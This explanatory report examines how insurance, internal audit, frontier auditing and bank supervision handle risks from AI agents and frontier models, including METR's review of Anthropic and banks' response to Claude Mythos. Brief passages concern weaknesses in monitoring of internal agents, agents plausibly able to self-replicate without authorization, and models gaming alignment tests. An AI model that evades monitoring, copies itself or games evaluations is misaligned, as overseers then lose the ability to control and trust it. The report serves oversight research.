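The first three terms give the expected loss. Suppose the invoice agent makes 1.2 million payments a year (exposure), 0.01 percent go wrong beyond recovery (probability), and the average payment is $2,000 (severity). The expected loss is $240,000. The next three terms adjust it. Say the insurer multiplies by 0.8 because software caps each payment, by 1.2 because errors in finance are costly, and by 1.25 because many clients might suffer the same fault at once. That gives $288,000, and a margin of 10 percent of the premium brings the premium to $320,000. Without the caps, the system factor might be 1.2 instead of 0.8, and the premium would be $480,000. The bank would therefore save $160,000 a year by capping payments, whether or not an examiner required it.

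These adjustment factors are invented, but insurers in other fields adjust premiums by similar amounts. Cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25 percent for strong security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by about 40 percent after engineering inspections. For AI agents, insurers would estimate the probability of a loss mainly from tests, because past claims are few and soon out of date. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses from records of what agents actually did.

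AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, is meant to supply the tests. Auditors check a company's policies and technical controls, and testers try to make the agent leak data, misuse its tools or produce harmful output. The agent must reach set scores to earn a certificate. AIUC repeats the tests and revises the standard every quarter. To guard against invented answers, for example, AIUC-1 prescribes citations that users can see and filters that check each answer against its sources. ISO 42001 doesn't mention invented answers. ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, says its platform went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories.

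AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before 2008, when the companies they rated also paid them and ratings proved too generous. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC would bear the losses from a badly certified agent. This is a better safeguard than most auditors offer, but only to the extent that AIUC, rather than a partner insurer, pays the claims. Fortune (2025) also reported that an Anthropic cofounder has invested in AIUC. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, an AIUC employee treated it as an open question whether outside verification would become box-ticking.

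AIUC-1 has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying model, so the bank's discount rewards better software around the model but puts almost no pressure on the model's developer.

### What cyber insurance did for security

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to find ways to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which protections worked and reward clients for adopting them, much as fire insurers reward clients for installing sprinklers. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that this approach mostly failed and that AI insurance would fail for the same reasons.

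Most cyber insurers reportedly set prices by a client's revenue and industry, so better security hardly changes the premium. They rely on questionnaires, which can't show whether a company that uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) left some old accounts without it. Insurers also lack data because companies hide incidents, and some insurers avoid collecting details that people suing their clients could obtain. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise. In 2022 Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents to the government.

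Older research supports much of this. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) found only one known case of an insurer refusing a claim because the client had not followed its stated security practices, and inferred that most insurers never audited. In *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020), an underwriter said clients usually had to report mid-policy changes only after a takeover or a fairly large acquisition. A bank that replaced the model behind its invoice agent would probably not have had to report the change under such terms.

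There is also some evidence that cyber insurance reduces risk. After the ransomware surge, insurers began to demand multi-factor authentication, and Tech Policy Press credits them with making it standard. Trout and colleagues report that the gap in loss ratios (the share of premiums that goes to paying claims) between the best and worst quarter of large US cyber insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, which suggests that careful insurers had safer clients. They also cite a German survey in which losses rose by about 70 percent over four years at insured companies, compared with 250 percent across the economy.

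Neither figure proves that insurance made anyone safer. A careful insurer can get a low loss ratio by choosing clients that were already secure, and companies that buy insurance may differ from those that don't. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* describes the opposite bias, in which raw data can make precautions look harmful because companies often invest in security after an attack. Broker data has similar problems. Recamara, in *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims*, reports that companies that rehearsed for an attack were 13 percent less likely to have a serious one, but those companies probably take other precautions too.

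Researchers who compared companies that bought cyber insurance with similar companies that did not found no evidence that buying it raised the risk of an attack. This suggests that critics exaggerated the danger of ransomware gangs targeting insured companies in the expectation that an insurer would pay. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance-industry think tank, calls cyber insurance a powerful but "under-realised" governance mechanism. That seems about right for its role in setting minimum standards for basic security, although it took a costly surge in claims to bring those standards about.

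Insurers have done more to improve safety in anesthesia than in cybersecurity. Starting in the 1980s, they shared confidential malpractice claims with American anesthesiologists, who used the claims to develop safety practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for doctors who adopted these practices. Anesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, partly because of better equipment. The project worked because insurers pooled their data. Cyber insurers long treated their data as a trade secret, and major ones did not form a joint venture to share it until 2021.

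### Correlated losses

Insurance works best when clients' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million loss. It expects ten losses a year, would rarely see more than 20, and can operate on $12 million a year in premiums. But if 300 of the companies use the same model and a faulty update causes each of them a $1 million loss, the insurer owes $300 million, or 25 years of premiums.

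Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model. This helps protect insurers' solvency, but it removes most of their reason to care how the developer builds the model. The exclusion is also hard to apply. To tell whether the model or the vendor's instructions caused a wrong payment, investigators may have to rerun the case on the model alone, which they can do only if the vendor kept good logs.

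Under one proposal, insurers would recover some influence by working with developers. With the client's agreement, a developer could tell an insurer which model version the client runs, which safeguards are on and how often the agent takes high-impact actions. Insurers would get better information than a questionnaire provides, but it would be about the client, and the developer would supply it.

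### Damage larger than any policy

Insuring against frontier risk would require cover for the developer itself. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that ordinary policies almost certainly exclude nuclear harm, war-like acts and critical infrastructure failures, and that no company can buy much more than $20 billion of cover in total. By comparison, the direct health losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone exceeded $10 trillion.

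The limit also weakens the incentive that premiums give developers to reduce risk. Suppose a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its policy pays up to $2 billion. Society's expected loss is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's is $2 million. If better testing halved the risk, society would gain $500 million a year and the insurer $1 million, so the insurer could justify only a small discount. Trout answers that a high enough limit still gives developers enough incentive, because extra damage beyond some level probably doesn't change how careful a company is.

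Trout doesn't expect the market to produce catastrophe cover by itself, since large developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries. He proposes requiring the few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, from an insurer outside their corporate group. Commercial insurers would probably refuse to write policies that large, so he wants developers to form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that its customers own. It could inspect members, help them lend each other engineers and pay for safety research that no single company would fund.

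Nuclear power is the main precedent. In the 1970s insurers put the chance of a serious accident at about 1 in 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right, while a government study had estimated 1 in 20,000. Insurers were thus able to judge a new technology well despite scarce loss data. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators set up an inspection body, and their mutual insurer gave discounts to plants that did well. Serious incidents then declined sharply. But frontier models change every few months, while reactor designs change slowly enough for engineers to study them for years. The nuclear operators also organized only after an accident.

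A mutual could also protect its members instead of the public. Under negligence law, courts often judge a company against the usual practice of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can limit claims by keeping that practice undemanding. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that California's SB 53 instead focuses on disclosure and caps financial penalties at $1 million, which is too little to make a frontier developer look for insurance.

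## What frontier developers and their auditors take from enterprise risk management

Customers and insurers have so far had little effect on how frontier developers test their models, but developers can borrow risk methods directly from banks. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has argued since 2023 that they should. The European Union's code of practice now includes something close to what he proposed.

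### Three lines of defense at a developer

Schuett's *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023) describes how a developer could divide risk management duties as banks do. Research and product teams form the first line, and their managers answer for the risks of what they build. Risk, legal and compliance staff form the second line, which advises and challenges the first. Internal auditors form the third line and report to the board instead of the chief executive.

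Suppose a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software. The head of research owns the risk that somebody misuses this ability. The second line decides which tests the model must take before release and questions how the research team interprets the results. Later, the auditors check whether the team ran those tests on the version it released, and tell the board if it didn't. Schuett hoped the scheme would expose gaps, such as a risk that every team assumed another team was handling.

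Schuett argued for the third line, internal audit, in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). A board learns about risk mostly from executives, who usually want to release the model. Auditors give the board a second source, and employees who see colleagues break a safety rule can report it to the auditors without asking a manager. Schuett accepts that an internal audit function may not be enough, but thinks developers should not skip such an obvious step.

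JPMorgan had risk staff, validators and auditors in 2012 and still approved a flawed value-at-risk model, so having these checks does not guarantee that they work. They are probably harder to run at an AI developer, because most people who could challenge a frontier research team already work in one, whereas a bank can hire validators from a large pool of statisticians.

As of December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have published a complete three-lines structure for frontier risk, but several have parts of one. Microsoft's 2025 framework puts its frontier models under the company's independent internal audit and board oversight. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews test results. The group resembles a second line, except that it only makes recommendations and management decides. Anthropic has a responsible scaling officer for its safety policy,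 currently the co-founder Sam McCandlish, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). A bank would normally want someone further from the business in that job, though a bank's chief risk officer would also own company stock.

A stock market listing may lead a developer to set up internal audit before safety researchers can persuade it to. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, although Nasdaq does not. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to go public in November. But corporate auditors usually start with the accounts. Alphabet and Meta have had internal auditors for years, and no listing rule requires those auditors to examine what a model can do to a computer network.

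### How law passes the methods on

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice divides responsibility for severe risks into four roles, the three in Schuett's scheme plus the board. A board committee oversees the risks. Senior managers, such as the head of research, own them. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the owners and must not also run research or product development. The head of internal audit, or someone equivalent, provides assurance, with outside help where appropriate.

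Signing the code is voluntary, and small developers can simplify the roles. But signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine general-purpose model developers that don't comply.

Developers that sign must also define risk tiers in advance, mainly by what a model can do, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. Banks use tiers to decide how much validation each model gets, whereas under the code, a model that reaches a tier needs stronger safeguards before the developer can go ahead. Independent outsiders should normally test the model. A developer can skip this if the model is no riskier than one it has already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a lot while so few people can do this testing.

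California's SB 53 is looser. Since January 2026, it has required large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO 42001 are the obvious candidates. Developers must also describe how they use outside assessors, protect unreleased models from theft and make sure staff follow the published framework.

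SB 53 does not require developers to meet any particular standard, so a developer with modest practices can comply by describing them accurately. An ISO 42001 certificate is convenient to cite. However, a developer that violates its published framework breaks the law. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a requirement for annual independent audits starting in 2030. They kept a requirement that large developers give employees an anonymous way to report dangers and pass those reports to directors every quarter, which is one of the jobs Schuett wanted auditors to do.

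### Deciding how much risk to accept

A bank usually decides how much it is willing to lose before it decides how strict its controls should be. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the French nonprofit SaferAI, applies this order to frontier models. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, meaning the most harm it will accept at a given probability. It then chooses a key risk indicator, such as a score on a hacking test, and a key control indicator, such as the share of malicious requests that its safeguards stop. If the risk indicator passes its threshold, the control indicator has to pass one too. SaferAI wants developers to do most of this before the final training run, when changing course is still easy.

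For example, a developer might accept one chance in 1,000 each year that its model helps cause a cyberattack costing over $1 billion. Suppose it estimates that once a model solves 60 percent of the hacking test, 200 capable criminals a year will try to use it, each with one chance in 1,000 of causing such an attack. Without safeguards, the expected number of attacks is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 a year. To bring that down to 0.001, the developer would require safeguards that stop 99.5 percent of attempts once a model scores 60 percent.

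Credit-risk departments do this kind of arithmetic routinely, but nobody knows how many criminals would try or how often they would succeed. If each had a one in 100 chance of success rather than one in 1,000, safeguards that stop 99.5 percent would leave ten times the accepted risk. The exercise still helps because a reviewer can dispute an explicit guess of "one in 1,000" more easily than a statement that the remaining risk is low.

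Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built on the NIST framework that many enterprises already use. Their profile for general-purpose AI, first published in 2023 and updated in 2025, adds specific actions for developers to the framework's broad outcomes. These actions include setting thresholds for unacceptable risk, attacking the model before release and deciding at several stages whether to continue. A 2026 profile for agents also covers limiting an agent's permissions and keeping the ability to shut it down. Both documents would be familiar to a compliance officer who knows the NIST framework, which makes them a good link between enterprise compliance and frontier AI oversight. Both are voluntary, and developers choose their own thresholds.

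### What a frontier audit would involve

Outsiders also need a way to check whether a developer follows its own framework. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent experts deep, secure access to non-public information. They would verify the developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its practices against its own policies, regulations and industry best practice. Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organizations that could perform such audits, including METR, so they have some stake in the proposal.

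The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behavior, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how far to trust an audit.

| Level | Access and evidence | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited non-public information about a particular system, much of it from the company | The system has certain properties, if the company's information is right | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier developers |
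| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a look at the whole organization | The company manages its main risks roughly as it claims | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Deeper access across systems, processes and risks, with few assumptions left unchecked | The same, with considerably more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough access to detect deliberate deception | The company is not hiding anything that matters | Not yet feasible |

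Suppose a developer claims that it always tests a model before its own staff use it. At AAL-1, an auditor might test one model and read the developer's account of when it ran the tests. At AAL-2, the auditor could also interview the testers and read the minutes of the meeting that approved the model. At AAL-3, the auditor might compare test dates with the company's logs of when staff first used each model, but this could miss a model the company had kept out of the logs. To rule that out at AAL-4, the auditor would have to account for nearly all of the company's computing power, and nobody knows how to do that reliably without exposing the company's secrets. Governments would probably want AAL-4 for a treaty, since each signatory would have to assume that others might cheat.

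Frontier auditing requires much more than an ISO 42001 audit, whose scope the company chooses. Frontier auditors would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and could choose their own measures. They could also have access to the model's internals, the training process and how the company divides computing power between projects. Bank examiners are a closer comparison, though even they would rarely study how a model works.

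Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire automatically once their assumptions stop holding, which can happen within days or weeks. Hsu and colleagues proposed much the same for approvals of banks' AI agents. Brundage and colleagues borrow from financial auditing the idea of a body to oversee auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US-listed companies. The body could set standards and revoke an auditor's accreditation. If it rechecked some of the auditors' work, it would repeat one of the measures that made the Gujarat pollution audits honest. Developers might still pay their own auditors at first, but the proposal calls for urgent work on alternatives.

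Ajeya Cotra of METR worries that talk of auditing has run ahead of the science. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that developers don't make standardized safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment test only because its training taught it to game that test.

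This is a strong objection to certifying that a model is safe, but it applies less to other claims. Auditors already know how to check whether a company ran a test when it said it did, who can copy the model's weights, and how much computing power went to safety research. They could start with those questions while researchers work on the harder ones.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best test of these ideas so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of any speed-up came from AI doing the research. If AI speeds up its own development, each new model could help build the next one sooner, leaving people less time to find problems.

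METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and recommended regular outside assessments of the risks from developers' own use of AI. METR also worked with Redwood Research, another safety organization, on a three-week exercise at OpenAI that found weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its internal agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI reported fixing those that affected its live systems, but METR has not checked the fixes.

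The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the Anthropic project from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny and Mowshowitz (2026) report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and received benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training, computing power and headcount, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given them.

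On the AAL scale, this access went beyond the baseline and came fairly close to AAL-2. But METR studied one question, whereas an AAL-2 audit would assess the company's risks as a whole.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence is a composite of many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

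METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. If the effects add, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI and 2 times with it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. The evidence is weaker for open-ended work, because a benchmark needs answers that a computer can grade.

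### What Anthropic published and what it held back

Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for acceleration of this kind. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It gave METR a private version with a central estimate just below 2, adding that the estimate was more likely too high than too low but that the true factor might plausibly exceed 2. Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one indicator implied 1.97. The public wording is literally true of 1.97, but a reader would probably imagine a lower number.

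METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the public report understated the acceleration. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, so METR's criticism may not have prompted the filing.

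METR (2026) was harsher about the evidence in an earlier review, in May, of Anthropic's February claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a small survey of its staff, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. A bank validator who reached that view would record a finding against the documentation, normally before the bank used the model.

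Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from METR's reports. In the acceleration assessment, it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since faster progress by competitors could itself increase frontier risk. But without that evidence, readers have to rely on METR's judgment. METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

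Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report. Bank supervision offers a less public model, in which examiners see confidential material that the public never does. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the board and, in some cases, regulators. Under such an arrangement, an official could at least check whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusion.

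Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion. A company's claims about how much computing power it devotes to safety are easier to verify than almost anything else METR looked at.

### What a bank validator could have done

A skilled validator from a large bank could have done roughly half of this work.

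| Step | Could a bank validator have done it? |
|---|---|
| Compare the survey answers with the summary and find the miscounted one | Yes |
| Recalculate the speed-up from the private figures and compare it with the public wording | Yes |
| Repeat the trend estimate under other assumptions | Yes, with help on what the benchmarks measure |
| Check how computing power was divided | Yes, or an internal auditor could |
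| Judge whether researchers' accounts of their own speed are reliable | Partly |
| Estimate how much of the speed-up AI caused | Probably not |
| Judge whether a bottleneck will slow progress next year | No |

The first four steps are ordinary model validation. The fifth requires some knowledge of how people misjudge AI. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated an average speed-up of about 12 times from the best internal model, which METR reasonably treated as very loose evidence. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them by 19 percent. A validator would distrust self-ratings but might not know how large the error could be.

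The last two steps depend on knowing how developers train models and which parts of the work hold them back. Most of that knowledge is inside frontier developers, which makes it hard for reviewers to be independent. One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic during the project, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, though it received free use of the company's models, and it acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticizing redactions. A bank's validators face similar pressure from the business lines they review, but they don't need those lines' goodwill to get access to the bank's models.

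The largest difference between a bank's model reviewers and METR is authority. At JPMorgan, a new model normally needs the review team's approval before use. METR could not stop Anthropic from using or releasing anything, and its review of the February report came out three months after the model. However, METR published its criticism, which bank validators almost never do.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has since begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. This would let evaluators follow a model during training instead of reviewing a report months later. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

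Another of Anthropic's evaluators comes from enterprise consulting. The company's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test Claude models and their safeguards from inside Anthropic. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. If half of the combined sum went to specialists at $500,000 a year each, it would employ about 400 of them for the five years, so the partnership could become one of the main ways for people with enterprise experience to enter frontier oversight.

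Accenture knows how large companies use AI, which should help it spot failures that laboratory researchers would not think of. It also earns money by helping clients deploy Claude, so a damaging finding could hurt its sales. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include financial independence from the company they evaluate. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it.

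## How banks and supervisors responded to Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. Banks are obvious targets for anyone with such a tool, so the following months tested whether their existing staff and methods could cope with a new frontier risk, and whether their supervisors could keep up.

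### Why Anthropic held the model back

In Anthropic's tests, Mythos found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and worked out how to exploit them. A memo from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), describes engineers with no formal security training who asked the model to look for flaws overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning. Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically to do this. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so other developers' models were likely to acquire it too. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a similar jump in AISI's tests that month.

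Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, and software makers had repaired less than 1 percent of them. A public release would have helped attackers find and use the unrepaired ones. Anthropic instead set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to a small group of companies, including JPMorgan Chase, and to about 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. They could start repairs before similar models became widely available.

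### From a private warning to a stress test

On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Citigroup, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend, and that the Bank of Canada met Canada's major banks three days later. In Britain, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which the Bank of England and the trade body UK Finance co-chair, discussed Mythos on April 22 and concluded that the industry was prepared.

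On May 15 the British Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA told financial firms to find and fix flaws faster, watch their suppliers and be ready to recover from an attack. Their joint statement, published by the FCA, created no new expectations. A few days later, *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve and the OCC were pausing some cyber examinations of the largest banks to give the banks time to strengthen their systems.

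By June, US examiners were asking about AI in routine bank examinations, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). They wanted banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions screening, and asked whether the banks had kill switches. By October, three US regulators were also asking whether banks used Chinese-developed models and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

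Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, warned at the end of August 2026 that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks enough to undermine confidence in the whole financial system (*FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*). One reason is that so many firms depend on the same few technology suppliers. He wanted firms to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", meaning empty machines, in case an attacker has corrupted everything on the old ones.

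The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, judged that cyber and operational risks had risen significantly and noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents. The Bank will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test will examine how firms and the wider sector respond to disruption and restore their services. In December, the authorities planned to rehearse how they would coordinate if several incidents involving frontier AI happened at once.

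### Who did the work inside banks

Security and technology staff seem to have done most of the work of responding to Mythos. Noonan and colleagues describe secretive teams at JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs that worked with the model, and banks that dealt directly with intelligence agencies to map threats. Goldman also brought in its security vendors. Dimon thought JPMorgan had "hundreds of people" on the problem full time. In 2024, Evident had found 249 responsible-AI employees at 50 large banks. Even if that number has since tripled, JPMorgan may have had about as many people working on Mythos as dozens of banks have working on responsible AI.

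AI governance tools were a poor fit for the problem. A bank's AI inventory lists the models it uses, but Mythos threatened banks that had never used it. To repair flaws quickly, a bank needs a complete list of its devices and software, which its technology department keeps. Validators assess models for the bank's own purposes, which does not help when the danger comes from an attacker's use. The revised US model risk guidance, which excludes generative AI, came out ten days after the Treasury meeting, but the agencies had probably drafted most of it before they heard of Mythos.

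The British joint statement supports the same conclusion. Four of its five areas (vulnerabilities, suppliers, protection, and response and recovery) belong to security, supplier management or operational resilience. Operational resilience teams plan how a bank will keep its important services running when something breaks. These teams had an advantage because they already assumed disruption would happen and didn't need to know which model had caused it.

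There is some evidence that AI governance staff mattered too. Under the statement's first area, governance, boards should understand frontier AI well enough to oversee the control functions. AI governance staff would normally help answer the June examination questions on guardrails, human oversight and kill switches. In a consultation that began in June, the Financial Stability Board proposed twelve practices for adopting AI responsibly, one of which covers cyber risk. In July the Bank of England started a forum where large financial institutions share what they learn from using frontier AI for defense. The forum publishes findings for both cybersecurity and AI practitioners, according to the Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026).

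Most of this concerns how banks use AI themselves, with much less on defending them against outsiders who use it. AI governance teams therefore probably played a small part in the spring of 2026, though this is unproven because the banks kept their response teams secret and may well have included a validator or two. It also becomes less true as banks use AI agents for defense. An agent that searches a bank's code for flaws can see some of the bank's most sensitive material, and security staff would benefit from a colleague who knows how to limit its permissions and test what it does.

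### The burden of repairs

Mythos exposed more software flaws than banks could easily handle. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) collects figures from software makers. By May 22, Anthropic had identified 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software but had reported only 1,596 of them, about 7 percent, to its maintainers. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in Firefox in one month, around 20 times its usual rate. In May the security company Palo Alto Networks disclosed 26 vulnerabilities, compared with fewer than five in a normal month.

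Each fix changes a working system and can break something. If a bank installs 200 patches a month and one in 1,000 causes an outage, it can expect an outage about every five months. If software makers release five times as many patches, it can expect one a month, or two if staff rush the testing and the failure rate doubles. Banks that share a supplier may also install the same bad patch at the same time. The Bank of England therefore warned that the volume of fixes could become a systemic risk even if attackers never used the new models.

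Finding the flaws was easier than deciding who should fix them. In *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026), Allison Sagraves, a former chief data officer of M&T Bank, says most institutions had "no clear owner for how quickly something gets fixed" and no way to sort so many flaws. Deloitte found that many had set up command centers and rules for escalating urgent problems. Compliance programs ordinarily include inventories, owners and escalation rules, which would have been useful here if banks had built them for software repairs.

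The pause in cyber examinations is good evidence that compliance can compete with security for the same people. Supervisors evidently thought the examinations would take time that the banks' specialists needed for defense. The people who described the pause said it did not mean less oversight, and examiners continued to deal with the banks on cyber issues. The pause does not show that AI governance programs were taking time from security teams, because the paused examinations were about security work itself. Examiners asked more questions about AI in the same period.

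### What supervisors could check for themselves

The April 7 warning rested on what Anthropic had told the government privately. Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, points out in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* (Notice & Comment) that the meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. The banks could not check the grounds for the warning. If a bank later suffered a serious breach, investors might sue its directors for ignoring a warning whose exact content nobody had written down. Shah wants supervisors to send a confidential written summary after any such meeting and to require each bank to pass it to its board's risk committee.

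A developer also benefits commercially when people believe its model is extraordinarily powerful. In Kutler and Weldon's article, Thomas Vartanian, who runs a center on financial technology and cybersecurity, raised the possibility that Mythos was a marketing strategy but concluded that it was much more than that. Independent tests support his conclusion. AISI found that the latest models, including Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were the first to complete both of its harder simulated attacks on company networks. GPT-5.5 also solved a reverse-engineering problem in under 11 minutes that took a human expert about 12 hours.

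The OCC gained some direct knowledge of Mythos by running its own trial in May. It does not appear to have published the results or how many of its staff can do this kind of testing. The Federal Reserve may have fewer people to spare. In October 2025, it told staff that it planned to cut its supervision division in Washington by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said in May, a month after the model's announcement, that the Fed would consider effective ways to supervise banks as it learned more about Mythos and similar tools.

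The Bank of England's July report took most of its evidence on what the models could do from AISI, METR and companies including Anthropic, and took security advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The Bank's staff noted that AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results did not show that a model could reliably break into a well-defended bank. They also cited METR's finding that AI agents used inside AI companies plausibly had the means to run unauthorized copies of themselves but could not do so robustly. From this evidence they concluded that the models still had real limits but that firms should not count on those limits lasting.

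That arrangement makes sense, since a central bank would struggle to hire as many hacking specialists as AISI and would duplicate its work if it did. But AISI tests models, so somebody else has to test banks. The Bank of England already has CBEST, a framework for testing financial firms' security using intelligence about real attackers, and is updating it to reflect what attackers can now do. A supervisor that wants to know whether a particular bank can withstand a Mythos-class attacker will learn more from such a test than from another briefing about the model.

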